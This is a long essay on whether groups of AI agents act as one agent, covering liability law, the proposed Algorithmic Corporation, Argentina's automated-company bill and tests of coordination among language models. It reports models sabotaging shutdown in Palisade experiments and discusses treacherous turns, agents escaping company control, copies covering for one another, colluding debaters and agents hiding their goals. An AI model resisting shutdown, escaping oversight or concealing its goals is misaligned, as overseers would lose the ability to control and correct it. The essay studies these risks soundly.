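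Ngo grants that coalitions can collapse, just as countries often fall into dictatorship, but he claims that countries that avoid dictatorship tend to overtake dictatorships. A commenter suggested that this may hold only until AI can do most human work. The historical comparison is weak evidence about software, because dictatorships may fail for reasons that would not affect D, such as officials who are afraid to report bad news.

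The same critic compared a coalition to the Portuguese man o' war, which looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small organisms with specialised jobs that cannot survive apart. The critic thinks a coalition that works this well is best understood as one ordinary agent whose members are just parts of a machine. Ngo agrees that coalitions and expected-utility maximisers would behave alike if they could plan about the world as precisely as the best chess programs plan in chess. Without that precision, he thinks an agent benefits from parts that can object to a plan even when they cannot refute it. C might distrust a very cheap supplier because such suppliers often cut corners, even if it can find no mistake in A's calculations. A merger that kept only C's goal of high quality could lose that doubt.

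Consulting every member on every decision also has drawbacks. *Coalitional agency* mentions organisational rot, in which a group becomes less effective as the boundaries between its parts break down, and suggests giving each subagent a clearly limited area of responsibility. The post leaves open what makes agreements between subagents binding when nobody outside enforces them. Old agreements are especially hard to sustain when the members that made them were badly mistaken. Ngo conjectures that an agent might still honour its predecessors' promises because breaking them would encourage its successors to break its own.

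### What an outsider can hold to account

For a supplier with a complaint, a coalition has a clear advantage over a merger because its members still exist and can be questioned, but the supplier may not know who they are. Lee and colleagues prove that, in their model, any group's distribution could have come from many different sets of members, and from any number of members above one. If something similar holds for real groups, a supplier cannot work out from the joint buyer's orders who belongs to it or how much influence each member has. To find out, the supplier would need a register of members and access to the coalition's records.

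Those records would be more informative for some procedures than for others. Records of an auction could show which member proposed a plan and how much it bid, while records of a random ballot might show only that the group drew B's vote.

A reviewer of Kulveit's dialogue sketched a model that makes the second case especially awkward. Two agents each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. An agent intends its choice if some beliefs and goals would make that choice its single best option. If both toss, each can pass this test, because each might believe that its opponent would anticipate any fixed choice. The pair fails the test when treated as one agent, because its joint toss is an even mixture of four results and an expected-utility maximiser could do at least as well by picking the best of them.

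By this standard, a coalition that tosses a coin between Alder and Birch does not collectively intend either result. Someone who rejects the independence axiom could reply that the coalition intended the toss itself. Either way, A and B agreed to let the toss select either supplier. If they knew that Birch had sold contaminated gloves, it would be a poor excuse that Birch was selected by chance. Even when nobody chose the result, an outsider can therefore hold the members accountable for the options they allowed and the procedure they chose.

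A sanction must also reach a member that can change what the coalition does. Suppose A's plan would save 2,000 but has a one-in-ten chance of causing harm that requires 30,000 in compensation. If the three members share the compensation equally, A's expected share is 1,000, so A would bid up to 1,000 for the right to carry out the plan. If A has to pay all of it, its expected loss is 3,000 and it has no reason to bid. But if A has only 5,000 to lose, its expected loss is 500 and the plan is attractive again. The sanction then deters A only if someone with more money, such as A's clinic, has to pay the rest and can control what A does.

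## Making an owner or a company answer for AI agents

If A's plan causes harm, many lawyers would have courts hold its clinic responsible rather than A. Others want courts to be able to sanction AI agents too, through a company that holds the agents' money. On both views, several AI agents can count as one because a single owner or company answers for whatever any of them does.

### Holding only people responsible

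Jack Balkin holds that law should only divide rights and duties among human beings. But many legal rules depend on intent, and an AI agent may cause harm that no person intended. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that people who use AI could escape liability this way, for instance in copyright, free-speech and criminal cases. They would have courts apply objective standards instead, such as a duty of reasonable care, which depend on conduct rather than state of mind. The duty would fall on the people who design, deploy and use AI, whom the paper calls "the real parties in interest".

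Suppose the joint buyer is trying to buy gloves that a supplier has set aside for a hospital, and falsely tells the supplier that the hospital is about to go bankrupt. The hospital might never be able to prove that a program meant to lie. Under an objective standard, it would only have to show that careful clinics would have checked such claims before their buyer sent them. If it did, the clinics would have to pay, and the court would not need to know whether the buyer was one agent or fifty copies, or which copy wrote the message.

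Developers may still argue that they could not have foreseen a harm because no AI agent had caused it in that way before. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that accepting this defence would misplace responsibility. For example, a developer can know that an agent told to speed up a connection might use somebody else's without predicting which router it will break into.

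In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal systems have treated some nonhuman things as legal persons for two thousand years, including companies, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers. All of them acted through human officeholders whom the authorities could find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents reverse this arrangement, because they act without legal status and sometimes without an identifiable human who is responsible. She concludes that legal personhood for AI is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the real problem is enforcement.

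### Sanctions for the agents themselves

Arbel and colleagues agree that owners should often pay, but think this isn't enough. They imagine a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage in a legal system that can punish only Walmart. The company can screen and supervise its staff, but it can't watch everyone all the time. The employee knows his own plans and can prevent the harm by not acting on them, so the law needs a way to deter him too.

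AI agents raise the same problem because people use them to avoid making every decision themselves. A manager who checked every order the joint buyer placed would gain little from using it. The owner may also be abroad, dead or bankrupt when the victim seeks compensation.

A defender of the human-only view can reply that people can decide whether to use an agent even if they can't watch everything it does. Ayres and Balkin want AI companies to bear the cost of the risks they create, which would affect how the companies design and train their systems and whether they use AI at all. If the clinics had to pay for everything the joint buyer did, they would have reason to choose a buyer with a good record and limit its spending, even if they never read an order. Developers can also retrain a model, whereas Walmart can't change a murderous employee in a comparable way. The reply is convincing when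 the owner is solvent and within a court's reach, but weaker when an anonymous user with no money runs a model that anyone can download.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal rules and attribute it under the principles of agency law. They think this would have the practical effects of AI personhood without granting it. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, doubts that existing contract, tort and agency law can close the accountability gap alone. Those rules work only if somebody can identify the responsible actor, trace the cause of the harm and establish who had authority, and if there is money to cover serious risks.

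### Which goals a sanction must reach

A fine will change an AI agent's conduct only if losing the money sets back the goals it acted for. This is why blaming Anna for everything did not deter her twin, Betty. Arbel and colleagues add that if the twins were content as long as either got what she wanted, Anna could also give Betty all her property before a court seized it. The court would then have to punish both.

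A court in Brazil did something similar with real identical twins. A DNA test could not show which of them was a child's father, and neither man would admit it, so the court ordered both to pay child support. The child got the money, but one man had to pay for what the other had done. The order made sense as a deterrent only if the brothers were covering for each other.

Thin identity links each AI action to a responsible human, but determining whether AI agents would cover for one another requires thick identity, which separates agents by their goals. Two copies of a Claude model might both aim to have users helped, no matter which copy does it. Taking money from one copy and giving it to the other would then deter neither. But if each copy aims to be the one that helps, they are rivals, and the same penalty frustrates the goal of the copy that loses the money. Philosophers call such a goal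 indexical because it refers to the agent that has it.

Experiments by Palisade Research offer a little evidence on how AI models treat their copies. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instruction was to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the prompt warned that no other copy existed and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that at least some models extend their self-interest to copies. However, the warning also made the shutdown sound more final and important, which might have increased resistance by itself.

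### The Algorithmic Corporation

Courts can't easily discover an AI agent's goals, so Arbel and colleagues propose a kind of company that wouldn't require them to. People would own this Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, and AI agents would run it. Arbel and colleagues suggest that the agents would organise themselves into a single agent with coherent goals. The joint buyer could become an A-corp in a few steps.

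The owners of the three clinics register the company and disclose their identities. As with land, later changes of ownership take effect only once they are on the public record. The company gets a unique number to distinguish it from firms with similar names. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Suppose the owners pay in 60,000.

The owners then give a secret digital key to an AI manager, which can use it to spend the company's money, sign contracts and settle lawsuits. The manager can grant other agents narrower permissions. The public register holds a matching public key and can list each agent's permissions, so a supplier's software can check an order against the register.

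Any act that carries an A-corp's certificate counts as the A-corp's own. An ordinary company can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee acted outside his job. An A-corp could not, because its agents would have no separate legal existence and a court could not shift the blame to them. A supplier could also hold the A-corp to what an agent had signed, even if that agent no longer existed.

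The owners would normally have limited liability, so they could lose what they had invested but not their other property. If the joint buyer caused 200,000 of harm, the victims could take its 60,000 but not the owners' houses. Arbel and colleagues defend this partly by arguing that owners would still have their investment at stake. Courts can also hold a company's owners personally liable in some cases, for example if they ordered the wrongdoing, mixed the company's money with their own or used the company to hide a fraud. Limited liability would also encourage people to adopt the new form. Arbel and colleagues would accept stricter rules, and ultimately unlimited liability, if experience shows they are needed.

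They expect many, but not all, businesses to prefer dealing with registered agents. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, and a money launderer may want an anonymous partner. They would therefore eventually require AI agents that take significant public actions to work through A-corps, and require businesses to check the agents' credentials. A milder rule would cover only high-risk areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

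### Whether the company would become one agent

Registration gives a victim one defendant, but the company might still be a coalition of agents with different goals. Arbel and colleagues offer two reasons to expect otherwise, one about incentives and the other about which companies survive.

The argument from incentives is that AI agents need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so a manager that lets an agent with other goals spend the company's money will have less left for its own goals. In one example, the copy of Claude that holds the key is told to book a flight to Istanbul, and another copy is told to book one to Copenhagen. The keyholder can't tell whether the other copy would be satisfied with any flight or would take the money for its own trip. It may therefore let the Copenhagen copy only research car services to the airport at first, and extend its permissions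 as trust grows. The Copenhagen copy has reason to accept, because it can do very little without the company's resources. Even agents with quite different goals could work for the company in exchange for computing time. The company as a whole would then pursue the manager's goals, just as a firm can pursue its founder's plans with employees who only want their wages.

This explains why a single manager would try to keep control, but not why the clinics would choose one. If A, B and C each held a key, each could spend the whole 60,000. Arbel and colleagues predict that agents in this position would race to spend it first. Yet the three could agree to spend 20,000 each, and if they kept the agreement, the company would survive as a standing coalition. A single manager may also misjudge its helpers. Arbel and colleagues accept that a copy with different instructions may have different goals.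 An agent that wanted broad permissions would have reason to hide that difference.

A company that gives broad permissions to agents with conflicting goals will waste its resources until it can no longer buy computing power, and then it will close. The companies that remain will be those whose agents pursue a coherent set of goals. Arbel and colleagues compare this to competition among human firms, which also eliminates many badly run ones.

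However, competition only removes companies that run out of money, and a company with incoherent goals can stay solvent. The joint buyer might survive for years with agents that worked against each other if the clinics kept paying its debts. Competition can also favour harmful companies, since one that profits from untraced harm may outlast a more careful rival. Many companies may have to fail before the coherent ones are left, and their victims will bear some of the losses. The two arguments make it plausible that many A-corps would act coherently, but a court could not infer that a particular company does so just because it is registered.

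*The Static Agent Assumption* replies directly to the proposal, objecting that it treats AI agents as persistent and stable when they may be neither. Arbel and colleagues have a partial answer, because an A-corp would continue to exist even if every agent inside it changed. A court would still have the same defendant, though its goals might have changed. If the manager's model were updated, a fine for an earlier act might fall on an agent that would never have committed it.

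### Objections to the proposal

The Algorithmic Corporation is a proposal that nobody has tried. Arbel and colleagues support it with analogies to human firms and general evidence about AI agents. They also built an online simulation to show how language models respond when legal penalties change, but it doesn't test how a real company of AI agents would behave over months or years.

Some critics say the proposal treats AI agents too much like people. Fines and prison work on people because they frustrate desires and cause fear and pain, which AI agents may not feel. Arbel and colleagues argue that penalties can work without feelings. Bacteria change course to avoid toxins, and an AI agent that finds a software tool unavailable looks for another. A penalty should similarly affect an agent's choices if it makes the agent's goal harder to reach and the agent knows about it. This seems right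 in principle, though it doesn't show how much a fine that might arrive a year later will affect a particular model's choices.

Another objection concerns "treacherous turns", in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to ignore people. The proposal might help against some escapes. An agent that secretly copied itself outside its company would have no registered assets, and sellers of computing power would have reason to prefer customers they could sue. But an agent that behaved well for years while planning to turn on people would gain more money and broader permissions. The threat of losing its assets also can't deter an act that would leave the courts unable to seize them.

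AI-run companies might also gradually acquire so much wealth and influence that people lost control of them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari similarly warned in 2026 that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib answer that AI agents are entering those systems anyway. They argue that registration, disclosure of owners and revocable credentials would make the agents easier to control. Those measures would show who owned a powerful company, but they would not limit how much it could own. An owner who never reviewed the AI manager's decisions would also have little control over the company.

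Insolvency is a more ordinary problem. If the joint buyer has 60,000 and causes 200,000 of harm, limited liability leaves the victims 140,000 short. Limited liability can also weaken deterrence, because a manager whose company has little left to lose may find a dangerous plan attractive, as A did with only 5,000 at stake. Legislators could require minimum capital or insurance, but this would make the new form less attractive to owners.

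Owners could make the shortfall worse by splitting one business among several companies. If the clinics' owners set up six buyers with 10,000 each, the victim of any one buyer could collect only 10,000. Arbel and colleagues expect registration fees, capital costs and internal inconvenience to discourage this, and they point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But even a few companies may limit what victims can collect. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), which they cite on the limits of owners' liability, a New York businessman had divided his taxis among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that this was not enough to make him personally liable to a pedestrian hit by one of the taxis.

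Splitting also brings back the problem of the twins. If the six buyers' AI managers share a goal and it does not matter to them which buyer achieves it, fining one buyer is like punishing only Anna. The public register would help a court if all six buyers had the same owners, but it would be less useful if unconnected owners used managers that happened to share a goal. The court would then have to investigate the managers' goals, which the A-corp was supposed to make unnecessary.

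Some agents may also be indifferent to what happens to the company's resources. A sub-agent told to get gloves by Friday might have no use for money on Saturday, so the prospect of a fine next year would not deter it. The manager would still have reason to supervise the sub-agent, but only if the manager's own goals lasted beyond Friday.

An agent can also cause harm without presenting a certificate. The household agents that entered the neighbours' networks had no contract to sign and nobody to identify themselves to. A supplier could use the A-corp's attribution rule to identify who had ordered gloves, but the neighbours' lawyers would need other evidence to trace the intrusion to a company.

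### AI-run companies in present law

The idea of a company without people is older than today's AI agents. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) cites the legal scholar Dan-Cohen, who described an "ownerless corporation" that computers could take over completely. He argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this and that outsiders would hardly notice the change. AI agents still have no legal identity. JURIST gives the example of a website where AI agents post tasks for people. When someone accepts a task, it is unclear who the other party to the contract is.

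American law on AI-run companies varies by state and type of company. In Delaware, the directors of a corporation must be natural persons. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, which can use a consensus algorithm to make decisions. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that existing law lets software control some kinds of company through private agreements.

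In *Algorithmic Entities*, Lynn LoPucki argued for banning companies run by algorithms because he thought they would mostly be useful for crime. He also worried that such companies would move to the places with the weakest rules. Arbel and colleagues reply that a country like the United States could require registration as a condition of access to its markets and computing power. Companies based elsewhere would then have a reason to register, though the requirement might do little about a company that didn't need those markets or that computing power.

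Argentina is considering a broader change. Its present law does not recognise a company without people behind it, as El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* explains. On 29 May 2026, the government sent Congress a bill that would create "automated companies". Article 14, quoted in MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, covers companies that do business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and need no employees for ordinary operations. These companies would answer with their own assets for any harm their AI agents caused. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found that the original text would have allowed boards of directors made up of AI agents, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*.

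Arbel, Goldstein and Salib welcome the liability rule but think victims may be unable to use it. They describe the word "Automatizada", which the bill requires in these companies' names, as "a label, not a leash". Without a register of keys and disclosure of the owners, a victim might not be able to find out which company's agents caused the harm.

The bill met other objections in a Senate committee in August. Ricardo Nissen, a former head of the agency that regulates companies in Buenos Aires, said its main purpose was to let business owners answer for nothing, as La Nación reported in *Senado*. The head of Argentina's financial intelligence unit supported the bill because he thought it would make companies easier to monitor and trace. Part of Nissen's complaint would apply to any company with limited liability. iProfesional's commentary *¿Puede una empresa dejar sus decisiones en manos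 de la inteligencia artificial?* distinguishes limiting owners' liability, which the law has long accepted, from having nobody responsible for a company's conduct, which it never has. A victim may collect money from an automated company under Article 14 and still find no one who can explain what happened.

On 19 August, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, announced that automated companies would need a responsible person. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) calls this a radical change from the original bill, although the final wording was still open. A separate bill on automated companies in the Chamber of Deputies, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, has "human responsibility" in its title and covers identifying the real owners.

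The effect of the Senate amendment could depend on its wording. Bullrich spoke of human control, but she also said that the board should include at least one "persona jurídica", a legal person such as a company, competent to control automated systems. If another company can fill that seat, a victim may have to trace that company's managers too before finding a human to question.

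## Testing whether a group behaves as one agent

A company register can show who owns the joint buyer, but not whether A, B and C act as one agent inside it. That depends on how they behave, so it might be possible to measure it by changing the buyer's circumstances and watching what it does. Jørgensen and colleagues have developed a formal test based on this idea. A group passes if a simpler model of one agent pursuing one goal correctly predicts how the group responds to such changes.

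### Two models of one group

A causal model consists of variables and the ways each depends on the others, so anyone can use it to work out what would happen if one changed. A causal game is a causal model in which some variables are decisions, made by agents that care about certain outcomes. In a detailed game for the clinics, A, B and C would each choose a vote. The votes would determine the supplier, and the supplier would determine what the clinics receive. The game would also represent how each agent's vote would change if prices, delivery times or the other agents' habits changed.

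The simpler game has only one agent, the joint buyer, which gives fixed weights to price, speed and quality. A kind of dictionary translates the three votes in the detailed game into one order in the simpler game. It also translates interventions, which are changes to the detailed game, into changes to the simpler one. If A's manager tells A to care less about price, for example, the dictionary might translate that into a lower weight on price in the joint buyer's goal.

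We can then predict the effect of the manager's instruction either by working out the three new votes and translating them into an order, or by translating the instruction first and working out what a single buyer with the new weights would order. The simpler game is a valid causal abstraction of the detailed one if both methods give the same answer for every intervention the dictionary covers.

The dictionary must be limited, because one that supplied a new goal after each order would make every group look unified. Jørgensen and colleagues set no general limit because they think the right limits depend on the case. A pass therefore means little unless we know which goals the dictionary allowed.

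### Actor and critic

The test solves a puzzle about actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning, where software learns from rewards. The system as a whole seems to aim at reward, but neither of its parts does. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and aims only to predict accurately. The actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano drew attention to the problem in 2019, according to *Discovering Agents* (2022). A reasonable-looking diagram of the system shows only the critic as an agent. Standard methods for inferring incentives from such a diagram imply that the system is not trying to influence the world or its reward. *Discovering Agents* concludes that the correct diagram has two agents, to which those methods don't apply. Jørgensen and colleagues show that a one-agent diagram can also be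 correct if the agent is the whole system and its goal is the reward.

Suppose the system must order gloves from Alder or Birch. Alder delivers on time with probability 0.3 and Birch with probability 0.8. The system receives a reward with probability 0.9 if the gloves are on time and 0.2 if they are late. An accurate critic predicts 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 for Alder and 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 for Birch, so the actor chooses Birch. If Alder's chance of being on time rises to 0.95, the critic's prediction for Alder rises to 0.865 and the actor switches. A single agent that wanted the reward would have made both choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the system's choices match such an agent's for any such probabilities in a one-step problem with two actions.

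The proof assumes that the critic always has the true expected reward of both actions. The simpler model also omits the critic, so the dictionary doesn't cover interventions on it. If Birch fed the critic false delivery records, the system might choose Birch when Alder was better, and the one-agent model would predict the wrong order. Anyone investigating that order would need the detailed model.

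### Shared goals and fixed habits

Two agents with the same aim may fail to form one agent, even though an actor and a critic with different aims can. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example that fits A and B. Suppose each agent gets a utility of 2 if they both order from Birch, 1 if they both order from Alder, and 0 if they split the order. If each makes the best response to the other's choice, they may settle on Birch, but they may also get stuck on Alder, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent with the same goal would always choose Birch, so the pair fails the test.

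The pair would pass if each agent assumed, when choosing, that the other would adapt to its choice. Whether a group acts as one agent therefore depends on how its members reason about one another as well as on what they want. This is a problem for the view that merged goals are enough, because copies of one program can share a goal completely and still settle on the worse supplier. D avoids the problem by making both choices itself.

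Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group cannot be an agent in any interesting sense if all its parts follow fixed rules. Suppose each clinic runs a script that orders 100 boxes whenever stock falls below 50. The scripts react to the stock, but they never change this rule, even if prices double or the supplier starts to deliver late. A group made only of such scripts cannot change its own rule either, so it fails the requirement that an agent's way of acting must vary with its circumstances. The proof also assumes that every intervention in the simpler model corresponds to one in the detailed model, and that the simpler model keeps all the distinctions in the information the group acts on.

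A result like this could be useful in AI debate, a safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. The method fails if the debaters secretly work towards a common goal. However, the proof only covers parts with fixed rules, so it would not apply to a language-model agent that makes new plans when its circumstances change.

### Five countries that vote on pollution

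Real groups will rarely match a one-agent model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely some simulated groups come to it. They created five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, between 99 and 412 in each. Every country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

u = aq − bq² − dQ²

Here q is the country's own pollution and Q is the total for all five countries. The number a represents the benefit of polluting, b makes the benefit level off, and d represents the harm from global pollution. All three differ between citizens. Because everyone cares about the total, the best vote in one country depends on what the other countries do. The simulation therefore searches for an equilibrium in which no citizen would gain by voting differently.

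The interventions lower citizens' values of a, as a tax or a campaign might. The simpler model replaces the citizens with five agents, one for each country, whose utilities have the same form as the citizens'. To build the dictionary, Jørgensen and colleagues first estimated how strongly each country reacts to global pollution. They did this by changing preferences only in the other countries. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in countries' goals.

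The model was tested on 500 new interventions against a baseline that always predicts the pollution levels from before any intervention. The errors below are averages, added up over the five countries.

| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error of the model | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | −95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | +9.3% |

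Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their utility functions and the country chooses the level that maximises the sum, much as D maximises a weighted sum of its founders' utilities. Payments between citizens give everyone an incentive to report honestly. The sum has the same form as the individual utility functions, so the country is exactly an agent of the kind the model assumes. The remaining error of 0.062 must therefore come from the estimation, so it roughly indicates how much error the method adds by itself.

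Under median voting, each country adopts the level in the middle of its citizens' votes. No formula guarantees that such a country acts like a single agent, but it nearly does, probably because the middle of a large group moves smoothly when many preferences shift a little. The task is also easy, because each country votes on a single number. List and Pettit's contradictions arise between connected questions, so clinics that vote on reliability, price and signing might act much less like single agents.

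A random dictatorship draws one citizen from each country and follows that person's preferences. Suppose citizens A, B and C want 100, 150 and 200 boxes, and a campaign lowers each figure by 20. The median falls from 150 to 130, as a one-agent model could predict. A random draw now gives 80, 130 or 180, so even someone who predicts the average of 130 will miss by 33 boxes on average, which is more than the 20-box effect of the campaign. In the simulation, the baseline's error was also nearly four times as large under this rule as under the others.

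The result suggests that outsiders would find it hard to predict a coalition using Ngo's random ballot as one agent with a steady goal, however fair its members thought the ballot. It does not rule out every one-agent model of a random dictatorship. The experiment measured how far one definite prediction fell from each outcome, but the formal definition of abstraction compares probabilities, so an agent that itself acted at random might fit.

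### What a pass leaves open

The equations of Jørgensen and colleagues imply that a country with a permanent dictator would pass the test perfectly, because the dictator's utility already has the form that the model gives to the country, though they did not simulate this case. Likewise, if A always decided for the three clinics, the joint buyer would pass even though B and C contributed nothing. The test therefore can't distinguish a group that forms a common view from one that a single member controls. It also can't show whom a supplier could sanction, because a buyer that escapes its debts by registering under a new name could pass too.

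A pass also applies only to the interventions that the testers tried. The simulated campaigns changed preferences by modest amounts, and a country that acts as one agent under a small tax might split into factions under a large one. There is also no natural cut-off for how much error is acceptable. A supplier forecasting next month's orders could accept more error than a court deciding whether the members had acted together.

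### Measuring groups of language models

Nobody has a detailed causal game for most groups of language models, so researchers have looked for statistical signs of unity instead. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4.1, play a guessing game. Each agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate and don't know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. If the target is 123, ten identical guesses can add up to 120 or 130 but never 123, so the agents have to behave differently from one another.

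Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first explained the game, the second also gave each agent a persona, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. He looked for synergy, which is information that several parts provide together but not separately. If two people each toss a coin and win when the coins match, you can't tell from one coin whether they have won, but you can from both. Redundancy is information that several parts each provide, like two clocks that show the same time.

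One of his scores is

S = I(V; V′) − [I(X₁; V′) + I(X₂; V′) + … + I(X₁₀; V′)]

V is the amount by which the group's sum misses the target in one round, V′ is the miss in the next round, and each X is one agent's guess, adjusted for the target. I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive score means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the summed contributions of the separate guesses do.

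After Riedl corrected for bias and trends over time, scores tended to be above zero with all three prompts, but only about 3.5% of groups passed a significance test at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. Pooled results like these may reveal a tendency across hundreds of groups, but they cannot show whether a particular group is unified. A second score, based on pairs of agents, identified 32% of groups, but only 18% of the groups whose agents were told to think about the others.

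Riedl found a clearer contrast when he calculated how well the guesses of three agents together predict the group's next error. The result was close to zero with the plain and persona prompts and clearly positive with the instruction to think about others. He concludes that only the groups with this instruction acted as stable, goal-directed units. However, these groups did not win significantly more often. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better, perhaps because they combined different roles with a common aim.

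The findings depend partly on the statistical method. When Riedl sorted guesses into three categories instead of two and removed time trends, the score based on pairs was significant for the plain and persona prompts but not for the instruction to think about others. When he compared the groups with simulated agents that never coordinate, only the groups given that instruction passed. He prefers the second comparison because it excludes patterns that arise when agents are only following the same feedback.

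Groups of agents running other capable models (Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3) also showed signs of synergy. Groups running the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B won at most 14% of their games and mostly swung between guesses that were too high and too low. Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned in circles about what the others were doing, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may coordinate differently.

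Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose synergy as a general requirement for calling a system's behaviour emergent. But emergence in this sense differs from unity. They note that cloned or perfectly synchronised parts can provide only redundant information, so ten copies that always placed the same order would show no synergy, although a supplier could sensibly treat them as one agent. Synergy can also arise without a common goal, and Riedl mentions that simple processes of contagion can produce it.

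Sometimes a model of the members is enough to predict what a group will do. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated networks of 1,000 agents that decide whether to share a political post. They asked a small model, Mistral 7B, whether it would share the post given how many contacts it had and how many of them had shared it, repeating the question 200 times for each combination. Without ascribing a goal to the network, they could use these answers to predict closely how far posts would spread and when a few early sharers would set off a large cascade.

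The predictions worked only if the measurements recorded how many contacts an agent had. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time, while an agent that saw 20 of its 100 contacts share it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. These agents had no memory and knew only what was in the prompt, which made them unusually easy to predict individually.

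A shared platform is poor evidence that its users form one agent, because even large numbers of agents on it may hardly interact. *Superminds Test* (2026) reports that researchers had their own agents post difficult exam questions for others to discuss on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and 98.4% of the posts received no comments. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) used 45 posts to ask agents for influential users or notable posts. The agents rarely recommended any, and their answers did not converge.

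### What would settle the question

To find out whether the joint buyer is one agent, the clinics could choose a goal for it in advance, such as the lowest total cost for all three, and list the changes they intend to make. They would fit a one-agent model to the buyer's responses to some of the changes and test the model on the rest. They would then compare the model's errors with those of a detailed model of A, B and C, and with those of a baseline that predicts no response.

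Some of the changes should be irrelevant to the goal, such as a new logo on a supplier's website. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) ran a similar test on a single agent navigating a grid. The agent mostly ignored irrelevant changes, but cues that merely looked like goals could mislead it. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest combining such tools with their own test.

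The most informative changes would set the members' interests against each other. Suppose a supplier offers A a private discount that saves its clinic 500 but costs the other two clinics 800, because their joint order shrinks. A single agent that wanted the lowest total cost would refuse. If A accepts, the one-agent model has failed. If A refuses, the clinics could return the members' deposits and repeat the offer, to check whether A refused only for fear of losing its deposit. The joint buyer would count as one agent, within the range of changes tried, if the one-agent model predicted its new orders and its response to offers like these about as well as the detailed model did.

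Investigators can seldom run such experiments after the fact. For instance, some 1,200 AI agents that used a shared message board in July 2026 left records of their messages and actions as evidence. Such records can show that agents divided up the work and followed a plan, but investigators would have to recreate the group and vary the conditions to show how it would have responded to different circumstances.

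## When a member gains by leaving

A member's options outside the group often change. If A and B find a better arrangement for themselves, a joint buyer that acted like a single agent in March may lose most of its members by April. A supplier could reasonably ask whether the group was ever one agent if its members were always free to leave.

A member stays in a group only if it gets at least as much inside as it could get outside, a condition economists call the participation constraint. A's alternative might be to buy alone or to leave together with B. A group can therefore offer every member more than it would get alone and still lose two members who would do better by leaving together.

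### Dividing the savings

Suppose A, B and C save nothing when they buy alone. Any two of them save a total of 80 a month by ordering together, and all three save a total of 100. An equal split gives each about 33.33, but A and B could leave C and take 40 each. C might respond by offering A 45 to leave B, which would give C 35. B could then offer C 40 and keep 40 for itself.

Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009), in *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*, say that a subgroup blocks a division if its members receive less in total than they could get by themselves. The core is the set of divisions that no subgroup blocks. If A, B and C stand for the three shares, a division in the core must satisfy

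A + B ≥ 80, A + C ≥ 80 and B + C ≥ 80

Together the three pairs need 240 to stay. Each member belongs to two pairs, so the pairs' shares can add up to only twice the group's savings, or 200. Every possible split therefore gives at least one pair a reason to leave, which means the core is empty. *On optimal partitions, individual values and cooperative games* (2015) gives almost the same example, with each pair able to get three-quarters of what all three can. When the three members are interchangeable, the core is empty whenever a pair can get more than two-thirds of what all three can.

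If all three together saved 120, the pairs' shares would add up to 240, because each member belongs to two pairs. Each of the three pairs needs at least 80, so each must get exactly 80; if one got more, another would get less than it needs. That always leaves 40 for the remaining member, so 40 each is the only stable split.

A health authority that wanted the clinics to buy together could pay them the missing 20 a month. Bachrach and colleagues define the cost of stability as the smallest outside payment, made only if everyone stays, that gives a group a stable division. Stabilizing a larger group might be expensive. If combining separate subgroups never reduces what they earn, the cost is at most √n − 1 times the earnings of a group of n members. For 100 members this limit is nine times the group's earnings, and the cost in some large groups comes close to it.

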